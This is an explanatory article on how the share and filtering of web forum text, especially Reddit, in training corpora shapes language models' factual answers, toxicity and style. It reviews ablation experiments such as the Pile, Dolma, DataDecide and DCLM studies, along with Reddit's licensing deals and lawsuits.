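# How the mix of web forum text shapes what language models believe and assert

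## How forum text enters a language model

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting text, one small piece at a time. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents. Some of these are forum text, which is what users write on discussion sites such as Reddit and 4chan, on question-and-answer sites such as Quora and Stack Exchange, and in the comments under news articles. Almost anyone can post in these places, and the text includes first-hand experience and expert answers that are hard to find elsewhere, along with jokes, rumours and confident mistakes. Developers decide how much forum text a model trains on, and researchers have tried to measure how that choice affects the model's factual accuracy (how often it answers factual questions correctly), opinions and tone.

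### Training on a mixture of sources

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. Given the words "Goldfish have a memory of three", a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and "seconds" will probably get a high one because people have written that sentence many times. (Goldfish actually remember things for weeks at least.) During training, a program feeds the model a passage and checks how much probability the model gave to each token that came next. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make those tokens slightly more probable next time. This first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, covers hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens and produces a base model.

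A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with four more questions, because many web pages consist of lists of questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset of example conversations. They then train it on judgements about which of two answers is better. Forum text can enter during pretraining or post-training, but most of it enters during pretraining, when developers need large amounts of text.

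A language model's training documents make up its corpus. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers often add books, computer code and encyclopedias. They then remove duplicates, spam and pages rated low by a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents. Some developers have trained their classifiers on Reddit answers. Developers also choose the data mixture, the share of training tokens that each kind of source supplies. Upweighting a source means giving it a larger share than it has in the raw corpus. If encyclopedia pages make up 2% of the raw corpus and 6% of the training tokens, each of those pages appears in training about three times as often as it would have without upweighting.

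All of this fits in one line. The quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, is a weighted sum over sources:

L = Σₛ w(s) × L(s)

Here w(s) is the share of training tokens that come from source s, and the shares add up to 1. L(s) is the average of −log p(token | preceding tokens) over the tokens from s. This term is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Upweighting changes the w(s), while filtering changes both the w(s) and the documents used to compute each L(s).

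The training loss does not measure truth. Suppose a question about goldfish appears many times in the corpus, followed by a myth 49% of the time and the correct answer 51% of the time. If a model assigns probability q to the myth and 1 − q to the correct answer, its average loss on that answer is −0.49 log q − 0.51 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.49. The best-fitting model therefore reproduces the frequencies in its corpus. Training does not push it to favor the majority answer or the correct one beyond those frequencies.

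### What "believe" and "assert" mean

From here on, a model "believes" a claim, such as the goldfish myth, to the extent that it gives the claim a high probability across many wordings. Whether language models have anything like inner conviction is disputed, but experiments on training data don't depend on the answer.

Testing many wordings matters because a model can seem to hold a belief under one wording and not another. A model will almost always complete "Goldfish have a memory of three" with "seconds", since few other words could finish the sentence, so a researcher who tried only this wording would conclude that the model believes the claim. The same model could give a low probability to "yes" after the question "Do goldfish forget everything within seconds?", which would suggest that it doesn't.

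A model asserts a claim when it produces that claim in response to a question. Models often assert what they believe, but not always. An assistant trained to stay out of party politics may decline to pick a side even though its probabilities clearly favor one. A model instructed to play a flat-earther will assert claims to which it otherwise gives almost no probability. Post-training most visibly changes what a model asserts. Researchers have to test each model and each claim to find out how much it also changes the underlying probabilities.

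### The source-mixture equation

A question seldom arrives without clues about where it might have appeared. Spelling, slang, length and punctuation all make some sources likelier than others, and a model that predicts text well has to use those clues. One can write this as

p(answer | question) = Σₛ p(s | question) × p(answer | question, s)

The first factor is the probability that a text containing this question comes from source s. The second is how often the answer follows the question in that source.

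In an invented corpus, forum pages supply 80% of the text and reference pages 20%. The answer to the goldfish question contains the myth with probability 0.6 on a forum page and 0.05 on a reference page. If the wording of the question gives no hint of its source, the model outputs the myth with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49. Rephrasing the question in the style of an encyclopedia, with the corpus and model unchanged, makes a reference page 90% likely and lowers the probability of the myth to 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105.

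The 90% takes a good deal of evidence. By Bayes' rule, p(s | question) is proportional to w(s) × p(question | s). Reference pages start at odds of 1 to 4 and end at 9 to 1, so this wording must be 36 times as common on reference pages as on forums. With the same factor of 36 one can work out what happens if the developer halves the forum share, from 80% to 40%:

| Wording of the question | Myth, forums at 80% | Myth, forums at 40% |
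| --- | --- | --- |
| No hint of source | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 36 times as common on reference pages | 0.105 | 0.06 |
| 36 times as common on forums | 0.596 | 0.578 |

The change in the mixture has a large effect on the model's answer to the neutral question and almost none on its answer to the one written like a forum post. An experiment that removes a source and tests the model with only one style of question could therefore find a large effect or almost none, depending on the style.

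The way a program picks its answers also matters, because it can turn a small change in what the model believes into a large change in what it asserts. If the program draws answers at random according to the model's probabilities, 49 out of 100 answers to the neutral question contain the myth. If there are only two possible answers and the program always picks the likelier one, every answer is correct, but a rise of two percentage points in the myth's probability would make every answer the myth.

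The equation follows from the rules of probability and is exact for the corpus, but it is an idealisation when applied to a model. The model receives no source labels and has to infer where text came from. It also fits rare questions badly and fills gaps from related text, and post-training changes its probabilities further. The equation is more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

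### Reddit's votes and Reddit's comments

Developers have used Reddit in two quite different ways, and a reader cannot tell from the site's name alone which one applies to a given model.

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) was trained on a corpus called WebText. Common Crawl was large enough but contained a lot of junk, and filtering it by hand would have cost too much, so OpenAI used Reddit users' votes to select pages. OpenWebText2 is a project that rebuilt and extended the corpus. According to its documentation, *WebText Background*, OpenAI collected the web addresses in all Reddit submissions up to December 2017 with a score of 3 or higher (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). It then downloaded the linked pages, removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages, and cleaned the rest with undisclosed rules. The result was about 40 gigabytes of text.

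GPT-2 was trained on the linked pages, not the comments beneath the posts, so Reddit's users influenced the data by selecting pages. The threshold of three points was low, and people upvote links because they are funny or infuriating as well as because they are accurate. Findings about WebText therefore reflect which links Reddit's users liked and reveal little about how those users write.

Reddit comments themselves went into the training data for OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022 to match OpenAI's GPT-3 and to give outside researchers models they could inspect. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) describe a corpus of roughly 180 billion tokens that includes part of Pushshift, an archive of Reddit discussions. Reddit threads branch because any comment can have several replies, but a language model needs a single sequence of text. They therefore kept only the longest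 chain of comments in each thread, which cut the Reddit corpus by about 66%.

This rule ignores votes. A chain grows long because people keep replying to one another, which doesn't mean any of them is right. If one user gives a correct answer that nobody disputes, and two others argue for thirty comments further down, the rule keeps the argument and discards the answer. It is unknown whether this happened often enough to matter.

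OPT's training corpus also relied on Reddit votes, through OpenWebText2, the successor to WebText. It also included comments from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

On a test of recognising racist and sexist statements, OPT's largest model beat GPT-3 in every setting, scoring 0.667 to GPT-3's 0.628 without worked examples, where 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues thought the many unmoderated social media discussions in OPT's corpus might have helped, but added that safety controls in OpenAI's public interface might have lowered GPT-3's scores. On a test of preference for stereotyped sentences, OPT scored 69.5 to GPT-3's 67.2, where higher is worse, and they named differences in training data as the likely cause. These explanations are guesses, because the two models differ in much besides Reddit text. Isolating its effect would require a matched pair of models, one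 trained with the Reddit text and one without.

### Crawls, licences and lawsuits

Forum text now reaches developers by two main routes. The older is the web crawl, in which a program follows links and saves the public pages it finds, including forum pages in whatever proportion they turn up. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noticed that from about 25 June 2024 Reddit used this file to exclude all crawlers from the whole site, although a request made through Google's testing tool apparently received a different version. The file can't block a crawler that ignores it, and it doesn't affect copies made earlier, such as the archive used for OPT.

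More recently, AI companies have begun to license forum text. In 2024 Reddit made a deal with Google, reportedly for $60 million a year, and a similar one with OpenAI. The Keyword's *Reddit explores new AI content-sharing deal with Google*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, values the licences Reddit disclosed that year at $203 million in total. The contracts allowed the companies to train models on Reddit discussions and to display Reddit content in products such as ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, the model-written summaries above its search results.

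In late 2026 the future of Reddit's licence with Google is uncertain. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the agreement was close to its end and that the two companies were discussing a renewal. It also reported that Reddit's leaders doubted the deal still served them, because Google's summaries were keeping readers from clicking through to other sites. According to The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content*, Reddit's executives reportedly want a usage-based price rather than a flat fee. Reddit announced no new licence with its quarterly results on 30 July, and its shares fell 21% the next day (The Straits Times, *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals*, 2026).

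In *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, Fischer (2026) reported on 29 October that Reddit would move to mostly logged-in use, partly to stop bots from copying its more than 27 billion posts and comments. Tests were to begin outside the United States before the end of the year, and people who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still see the linked page. Reddit plans to keep licensing its content. Its revenue from everything except advertising, including licences, was $48 million in the third quarter, compared with $847 million from ads. Future crawls will probably contain less new Reddit text, and developers with a licence will have an advantage over those without one.

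Two lawsuits concern copying without a licence. In the first, Reddit accuses Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of scraping its site to train them. Reddit sued under California law, with claims including breach of contract and unfair competition. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent all five claims back to San Francisco Superior Court (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). She did not decide whether Reddit's claims are valid. The order matters for training data because fair use, the defence that helped AI companies in disputes over books, applies to copyright claims but not to breach of contract.

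Reddit brought the second suit in October 2025 against Perplexity, an AI search company, and several data-scraping firms, including SerpApi, which Reddit accuses of taking its posts from Google's search results. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) criticizes the suit. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reported on 3 August that a federal judge in Manhattan had largely refused to dismiss the case. This ruling, too, comes before any decision on the facts.

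None of these deals or suits reveals how much Reddit text went into a particular model. Google and OpenAI do not publish the data mixtures of their leading models, so the w(s) in the loss are unknown for the systems most people use. Evidence about the effects of the mixture must therefore come mainly from open models and models that researchers train themselves.

### Text learned in training and text fetched by search

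Many assistants can also search the web when a user asks something. The software turns the question into a search query, retrieves some pages, and adds passages from them to the model's input along with the question. The model uses this input to write its answer, and its parameters don't change. In the notation above, the relevant quantity becomes p(answer | question, fetched text), and one fetched page can outweigh everything the model learned in pretraining.

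Reddit's licences allow both uses, so when an answer from ChatGPT resembles a Reddit thread, the resemblance alone does not show which use it came from.

The best-known example of forum text causing an error comes from search. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews answered a question about cheese sliding off pizza with advice to mix some non-toxic glue into the sauce. Readers soon traced the idea to a joke that a Reddit user had posted about eleven years earlier. AI Overviews draws on pages that Google's search engine finds at the time of the question, so the joke could have reached the answer even if the model had never trained on Reddit text, which Google had licensed only a few months before. The search engine retrieved a bad source and the model treated a joke as advice, which isn't evidence about the effects of training. Testing for those effects would have required asking the same model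 the question in several wordings with search switched off, and checking whether it still suggested glue.

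## Training with and without Reddit and other sources

In an ablation, researchers train matched models with and without one source. Each comparison needs its own pretraining run, which is expensive, so for years developers chose their sources mostly by habit and guesswork, and their choices differed widely. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) collected the known figures, in which dialogue, which includes forums and social media, made up 50% of the training data for Google's PaLM and 2% for Meta's LLaMA.

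### Removing one source at a time

Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models from scratch to test such choices. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, but the researchers knew of no larger published experiment of this kind.

To test the effect of sources, the researchers used the Pile, an open corpus of 22 collections, which they sorted into nine groups. They trained one model on the whole corpus and nine others with a different group removed from each. They then fine-tuned every model on the same questions and answers and tested it on 27 question-answering datasets, scoring its answers by how much their wording overlapped with the correct ones. They also measured how well the models recognised toxic text, such as insults, threats and profanity, and how often they produced it. The table shows six of the nine removals, with each score given as a percentage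 change from the model trained on the whole Pile.

| Group removed | Share of corpus | Question answering | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −4.8 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −1.4 | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3 | −0.4 | +4.2 |
| Code and maths, with Stack Exchange | 19.1% | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
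| "Social" | 1.2% | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

The Pile has no collection of Reddit comments, so this experiment can't show how those comments affect a model. The "social" group combines Hacker News discussions, chat logs, European Parliament proceedings, film and YouTube subtitles, and the emails of the energy company Enron. Stack Exchange is grouped with computer code and maths problems, so the result can't show whether removing its answers hurt the model while removing the code helped.

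The experiment does test the effect of Reddit's votes, because one of the sources it removed was OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Removing it lowered question-answering performance by about 0.2% for each percentage point of the corpus removed, about the same as for Common Crawl (0.18%) and half as much as for books (0.39%). The comparison is rough, since removing a quarter of the corpus probably does more damage per page than removing a fifteenth, but the pages Reddit users upvoted were not clearly more useful for question answering than those from an ordinary filtered crawl.

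Every model trained for the same number of steps, so removing one source meant training on more text from the others. Without Common Crawl, the share of everything else rose by 37%. The loss of 4.8% therefore reflects replacing Common Crawl with more books, code, court filings and other text.

The small gain from removing the "social" group is weak evidence that such text does harm, because scores fell by 3.5% on common-sense questions and rose by 3.5% on academic ones. The fall doesn't show that chat and subtitles in particular teach common sense, since all nine removals lowered the common-sense score, including the removal of biomedical articles (by 5.9%) and of legal text (by 2.6%), an unlikely source of common sense. Perhaps variety of any kind helps, as Longpre and colleagues argue. Or the one model that trained on everything may have happened to do well on those questions, which would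 make every removal look harmful. They trained each version only once, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

### Filtering for quality and toxicity

Developers filter individual documents more often than they drop a whole source. Longpre and colleagues tested two kinds of filter on C4, a cleaned copy of Common Crawl from 2019.

The quality filter used the classifier that Google built for PaLM, which gives higher scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Discarding the worst-scoring 9% of the corpus raised the question-answering score by 2.5%, even though the model had less text to learn from. The strictest filter discarded more than half of the corpus and still raised the score by 0.7%. Removing the best-scoring 27% instead lowered it by 3.1%. The classifier scores style rather than accuracy, so a correct forum answer in lower case with no paragraphs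 may score worse than a polished page of false claims.

They measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google service trained on people's ratings of online forum comments. It scores each document from 0 to 1. They trained models on versions of C4 without documents that scored above various thresholds, and one model on a version without the least toxic documents.

To measure how often a model produced toxic text, the researchers gave it the beginning of a passage, had it write 25 continuations, and checked whether Perspective rated any of them as toxic. To measure how well a model recognized toxic text, they fine-tuned it on labelled examples of hate speech and stereotyping and tested it on new ones. As before, the scores are percentage changes from the model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

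| What remained of C4 | Question answering | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 92%, without the least toxic text | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| 95%, without toxicity scores above 0.9 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| 76%, without toxicity scores above 0.5 | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| 61%, without toxicity scores above 0.3 | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| 73%, without low-quality text | +1.2 | +1.2 | +11.1 |

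The strictest toxicity filter roughly halved toxic output. Given harmless openings, the unfiltered model continued 41.8% of them with something toxic, compared with 19.8% for the filtered model. But the filtered model was also worse at recognising toxicity. On the hardest of the hate-speech tests, its score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples didn't make up for what the model had missed in pretraining. This matters for forums because moderation tools must recognise abuse. Longpre and colleagues recommended that developers of such tools keep the toxic text and reduce toxic output later, in post-training. Other researchers have since gone further by deliberately adding 4chan posts.

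The quality filter unexpectedly made the models more toxic. High-quality text isn't necessarily polite, and the books in the Pile had both high quality scores and unusually large amounts of profanity and sexual content.

The fall in toxic output is far too large to be chance, but Perspective both filtered the training text and scored the output. Any kind of abuse it misses would stay in the corpus and go uncounted in the results. The changes in recognition are less certain. The paper gives two sets of scores for the model trained on unfiltered C4, and on one test they are 91.2 and 93.1. These should be measurements of the same model, so a change of 1% or 2% is hard to trust. The 5.2% fall is more convincing, especially because recognition got steadily worse with each stricter filter.

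### Single comments or whole threads

Dolma, a corpus of about three trillion tokens from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, includes 89 billion tokens of actual Reddit posts, or about 3% of the total. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues describe the corpus in *Dolma* (2024). They took the posts from Pushshift, as Meta had done for OPT, but tried several layouts to see which produced the best model, whereas Meta had kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread.

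The first layout made each post and each comment a separate document. The second combined comments from the same thread into a dialogue but kept the opening post separate. The third put the opening post and all its replies into one document. The researchers trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each layout, stopping at 150 billion tokens to save money, and evaluated it on eight tests.

Single comments gave the best results. Soldaini and colleagues suspected that the artificial formatting needed to join comments had worsened results, but they left the question open.

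The layout matters even when the words are the same, because it determines which words a model sees together, and so what it can learn to connect. For example, someone might start a thread by asking whether goldfish forget everything within seconds. One user replies "yep, three seconds", and another explains at length that this is a myth and that people have trained goldfish to press levers. If the thread is kept as one document, a model learns that the question leads to the myth and that the myth leads to a correction. If the thread is split into comments, the model sees the question without an answer, the short reply without the question, and the correction without the claim it corrects.

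In the notation of the source-mixture equation, splitting the threads removes most of Reddit's evidence about p(answer | question, s), because the question and the answer are no longer in the same document. The model can still learn vocabulary and tone, as well as claims that a comment states in full. Splitting might therefore reduce Reddit users' influence on how a model answers questions while leaving their influence on its style mostly intact. That is a guess based on how training works, and the Dolma experiment doesn't test it. Soldaini and colleagues illustrate their result with HellaSwag, where a model can do well without having seen a conversation because the test involves picking the most likely ending to a short description of an everyday scene.

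Filtering changed the Reddit text at least as much as the layout did. The filters removed comments shorter than 500 characters (about 85 words) and those with fewer than three votes, partly because low-scoring comments more often provoke angry exchanges. They also removed posts that users had deleted or marked as adult, posts that moderators had removed, and everything from 26,123 banned or pornographic subreddits (Reddit's individual forums). The long correction would have passed with at least three votes, but "Yep, three seconds" would have been too short regardless of its score. The remaining text is a collection of short essays that Reddit users approved of, so experiments with it reveal little about the one-liners and squabbles that fill most threads.

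The institute's next major model report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), lists Stack Exchange text in question-and-answer format, rather than as single comments, among the sources for a later stage of training.

### Dolma with Reddit left out

The closest thing to a direct test of training on Reddit posts is a set of models that the same institute built for another purpose. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can use experiments with small models to predict which corpus will be best for a large one. They prepared 25 corpora, including the original Dolma 1.7 and versions of it without Reddit, without code, and without other ingredients. They used each corpus to train models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, and trained each combination from three random starting points, for a total of 1,050 models. They trained the largest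 models on 100 billion tokens.

This is a much better design than a single run per corpus, because it shows how much scores vary by chance. But the paper is about prediction methods and doesn't report separate scores for the version without Reddit, so it doesn't establish whether Reddit helped or on which tests. The models and test results are public, so anyone can compute the answer.

The answer may well be "too small to see". For some corpora, the standard deviation between repeated runs at the largest size reached 2 percentage points on most tests. With three runs on each side, the standard error of the difference between two corpora is then

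√(2²/3 + 2²/3) ≈ 1.6 points

and a difference on a single test has to exceed about 3.3 points before one can confidently attribute it to the data. If Reddit supplies about 3% of the tokens, as it did in the earlier version of Dolma, it would have to be remarkably good or bad text to move a score that far. An average over ten tests is less noisy and could reveal a smaller effect. For a comparison of single runs, like those in the Pile experiment, the same amount of noise would give a standard error of 2.8 points.

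Model size also matters. Magnusson and colleagues found that the better of two corpora at 150 million parameters was also the better one at 1 billion in about 80% of comparisons. Small models are a useful guide, but about one comparison in five reverses within that range, and today's leading models are far larger. Reliability also depends on the test. Even very small models rank the corpora fairly well on the easier set of school science questions, but results on questions about social situations are hard to predict at every size. Because Reddit contains so much advice about personal relationships, one would expect its effect to show most on these social questions, where small experiments are least reliable.

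Reddit has since disappeared as a separate source from the institute's main pretraining mixture. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes its successor, Dolma 3 Mix, as 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. A full breakdown appears in *SwaFlow* (2026), which reports on another family of models trained on this corpus:

| Part of Dolma 3 Mix | Weight |
| --- | --- |
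| Common Crawl | 76.07% |
| Scientific PDFs | 13.57% |
| Code | 6.89% |
| Maths web pages | 2.56% |
| arXiv papers | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% |

It is unclear whether test scores, legal caution or something else led to the change, so it doesn't show that Reddit posts made models worse. The corpus also still contains forum text, because three quarters of it comes from Common Crawl, which includes forum pages. After pretraining, the Olmo 3 models went through another training stage of 100 billion tokens that includes general-knowledge questions and answers, which could reintroduce material from forums.

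### Unlearning as a cheaper substitute

The DataDecide models took about 820,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, which few university groups could afford. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, tried to estimate what each source contributes without retraining from scratch. They took a finished model, Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and made it "unlearn" 48 datasets in turn, including popular and less popular Stack Exchange answers but no Reddit collection. Unlearning runs training in reverse, adjusting the parameters to make the chosen text less probable. Whenever the model got worse at predicting other text, they retrained it on samples of that text until it recovered. They stopped when the model predicted the chosen text no better than the original model predicted the same text cut up and shuffled. This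 probably removes too much, because a model that had never seen Wikipedia's maths pages would still have learned maths elsewhere and would predict those pages far better than scrambled fragments. Their own check also suggests that the method removes too much. After the model unlearned the maths pages, its perplexity on them (the exponential of the average loss, so higher is worse) rose from 5.60 to 28.14, but its perplexity on physics pages, which were not a target, also rose from 5.48 to 10.64. A drop in a test score could therefore come from losing the chosen source or from these unintended losses. Zhao and colleagues planned to check their conclusions by training a model from scratch.

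### What the tests measure

Most of these experiments judge a corpus by multiple-choice questions about school knowledge and common sense. The ten tests behind DataDecide come from a standard collection called OLMES. In one sample question in *OLMES* (2024), someone stands miles away from Mount Rushmore, and the right answer is that the mountains look smaller than in photographs. In a question shown on Stanford AIMS Lab's *DataDecide* page, Jesse pays a bill so that others can stay, and the task is to choose what they will want to do next. Magnusson and colleagues scored the models without having them write answers. A program calculated the probability the model assigned to each offered answer, adjusted for length, and counted the question as correct if the right answer scored highest.

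A multiple-choice test can miss a false belief that is not among its answers. For example, if a question about goldfish memory has four answers and none is the three-second myth, a model that gives the myth a probability of 0.49 and the correct answer 0.3 will still get full marks, as long as the other three answers are less likely than the correct one. A test for popular misconceptions has to include them as answers or let the model answer in its own words.

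The wording of exam questions is also a problem. A model will treat them as text from a textbook or a quiz site, and in the goldfish example the share of forum text had little effect on questions that sounded like reference pages. An ablation tested with exam questions could therefore show almost no difference from removing Reddit, while users who type "do goldfish actually forget stuff" get noticeably different answers.

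Developers use these scores to choose training data, so gaps in the tests also affect which models get built. The base-model test suite in *Olmo 3* covers maths, code, science, general knowledge and reading comprehension in detail, but none of its tests targets political opinion, tone or the repetition of popular myths. If a source changed only those, a developer relying on the suite would see no reason to keep or drop it.

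The toxicity measurements in the Pile and C4 experiments are an exception because they measure what a model writes rather than which answer it picks. Another kind of test, Paloma (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), measures how well a model predicts text from 546 domains, including the 100 largest subreddits. Soldaini and colleagues used it to compare six corpora and found that models trained only on web crawls predicted this range of text less well than models trained on a mixture of sources. But a model that predicts a subreddit well has learned how its members write, including their mistakes, so a better score could come with more false answers.

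A follow-up would take little compute because the DataDecide models are public. Someone could ask the versions trained with and without Reddit a few hundred questions about common myths, each in neutral, textbook and forum-like wording, and compare the probabilities of the true and false answers. Models of this size answer many questions badly, but differences between corpora often appear in the probabilities before they change the chosen answers.

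## Using Reddit's top answers to define good text

Developers discard most of Common Crawl before they train on it, so their choice of quality classifier affects nearly all of a model's training text, including the amount and kind of forum text. A classifier learns from examples of good text, and for years developers mostly chose Wikipedia, books and web pages that people had recommended. In 2024 a large group of researchers instead used popular Reddit answers mixed with text written by other language models. Their models did better on standard tests, and other developers have since adopted the classifier.

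### The DCLM classifier step by step

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DCLM, a benchmark for training data. Participants choose the data, while the model design, training code and tests stay fixed, so a difference in scores should come from the data. The raw material is 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl pages from before 2023. It excludes later pages because they contain more machine-written text.

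For their own entry, they extracted the text from the pages and used simple rules to remove spam and duplicates. To choose among the remaining pages, they trained a classifier on 400,000 examples, half positive (good text) and half negative.

Half of the 200,000 positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by language models. The other half came from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. Li and colleagues joined each question to its highest-scoring answer, taking the longest if there was a tie. They used a thread only if it had at least three comments, the question scored at least 0, and the best answer scored at least 5.

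The 200,000 negative examples were random web pages that had already passed the spam rules. Nobody had judged them to be bad, and many were probably fine.

The classifier itself is fastText, a small program that runs quickly on ordinary processors, which matters when there are billions of pages to score. It gives a weight to every word and every pair of neighbouring words, and calculates

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

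Here w₁ to wₙ are the weights of the words and pairs on the page, and m is their average. The score is 0.5 when m is zero, and it approaches 1 as m rises and 0 as m falls. Training adjusts the weights until the positive examples score close to 1 and the negative ones close to 0. Li and colleagues then scored every page and kept the top 10%, which left a corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens called DCLM-Baseline.

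The formula has no term for whether a page is true. "Goldfish forget but elephants remember" and "Goldfish remember but elephants forget" contain the same five words and differ only in some pairs of adjacent words, and nothing in training would teach the classifier which version to score higher.

Li and colleagues used Reddit's votes to choose the classifier's positive examples, but they used random web pages rather than unpopular answers as the negative examples. The classifier therefore learned to tell ELI5 answers from the rest of the web, and the votes did little to help it tell good ELI5 answers from bad ones. A confident, well-liked, wrong answer uses much the same vocabulary as a correct one. Using low-scoring answers as the negative examples would have tested whether a classifier can learn anything from the votes.

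### Changing the examples of good text

To find out how much the positive examples matter, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on several different sets of them. They used each classifier to filter the same web pages, then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens from each filtered set.

The table shows two of their measures. CORE is the average score on 22 tests of reading, common sense and knowledge, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. MMLU is a set of four-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, so guessing scores about 25.

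| Positive examples | Pages kept | CORE | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | Top 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | Top 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | Top 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| No classifier | All | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Top 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | Top 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Top 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

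The filter in the fifth row imitates the one OpenAI used for GPT-3. It is the only one with books among its examples, so the separate effect of the books is unknown.

All three conventional filters did worse on CORE than no classifier. Filtering for resemblance to Wikipedia may remove too much of the variety that these tests require. The lowest CORE score came from OpenWebText2, which consists of pages linked from Reddit. The best set of examples also came partly from Reddit, but it used answers written by Reddit users instead of pages they linked to.

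It is unclear how much of the gain is due to Reddit, because Li and colleagues report no run with ELI5 alone or OpenHermes alone. The synthetic instructions in OpenHermes could account for most of it. Li and colleagues also say they couldn't properly study variation between repeated runs. This matters less for the 3.5-point gap between the best filter and the GPT-3 imitation than for the smaller differences. Most of the MMLU scores are too close to guessing to rank the filters.

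The benefit was much clearer with a higher learning rate, which makes larger adjustments to the model at each training step. At that rate, the classifier raised CORE from 39.7 to 44.1 and MMLU from 25.5 to 38.3.

Li and colleagues' final model, also with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens and scored 63.7 on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 66.2 but used 6.6 times as much computing power. The final model's data also included separate collections of code and maths, and towards the end of training the team tightened the filter to the top 7% of pages. They did not train a matching model of that size without the classifier, so the best estimate of the classifier's effect comes from the shorter runs.

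### Adding Wikipedia and Stack Exchange to filtered text

Li and colleagues also tested whether adding well-regarded sources to web text helps models of 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv papers and GitHub code, in proportions taken from earlier models.

| Web text | CORE alone | CORE with the bundle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
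| RedPajama's web pages | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The bundle improved the three less strictly filtered corpora and slightly hurt the one the classifier had already filtered. To test whether the added sources needed filtering too, Li and colleagues ran the classifier on four of them and added only the best-scoring documents, one source at a time. Every addition still lowered CORE, from 31.7 to 31.5 with arXiv, 31.0 with Wikipedia, 30.6 with books and 30.0 with GitHub.

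These losses are small. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues treat a one-point difference between two models of this size as normal variation, and DCLM-Baseline on its own scored 31.1 in one experiment and 31.7 in the other. The results are good evidence that the bundle stopped helping, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

These results don't show that Stack Exchange is useless. It was tested only as part of the bundle, and the DCLM filter had already retained much of the Stack Exchange text in the crawl, so there was less to gain from adding more. CORE also gives little credit for what code and scientific papers are most likely to teach, and Li and colleagues did add code and maths to the final model's training data.

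### Which words and pages score highly

In *Predictive Data Selection*, Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated the weights of individual words in the released DCLM classifier. Each list below gives some of the largest weights and ends with one smaller example.

| Raises the score | Weight | Lowers the score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why | 672 | Comment | −466 |
| Answer: | 620 | Posted | −450 |
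| Additionally, | 600 | Comments | −377 |
| Edit: | 566 | Re: | −310 |
| ELI5 | 419 | blog | −233 |

The weights look enormous because the formula divides them by the length of the page. A page of 500 words has about 1,000 words and word pairs. If its score is 0.5, replacing one neutral word with "Why" raises the score to 0.66, and replacing it with "Comment" lowers the score to 0.39. On a 100-word page with the same starting score, the same replacement with "Why" would raise the score to 0.97. Short pages can therefore reach extreme scores more easily, which may be one reason the pages the classifier selected averaged about 2,500 characters, compared with 3,500 in the pool.

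Several of these words have obvious origins. Reddit users write "Edit:" when they change a post, and language models often use "Additionally,". Another high-scoring term, "assistant.", probably comes from instructions in OpenHermes that assign a role to the model.

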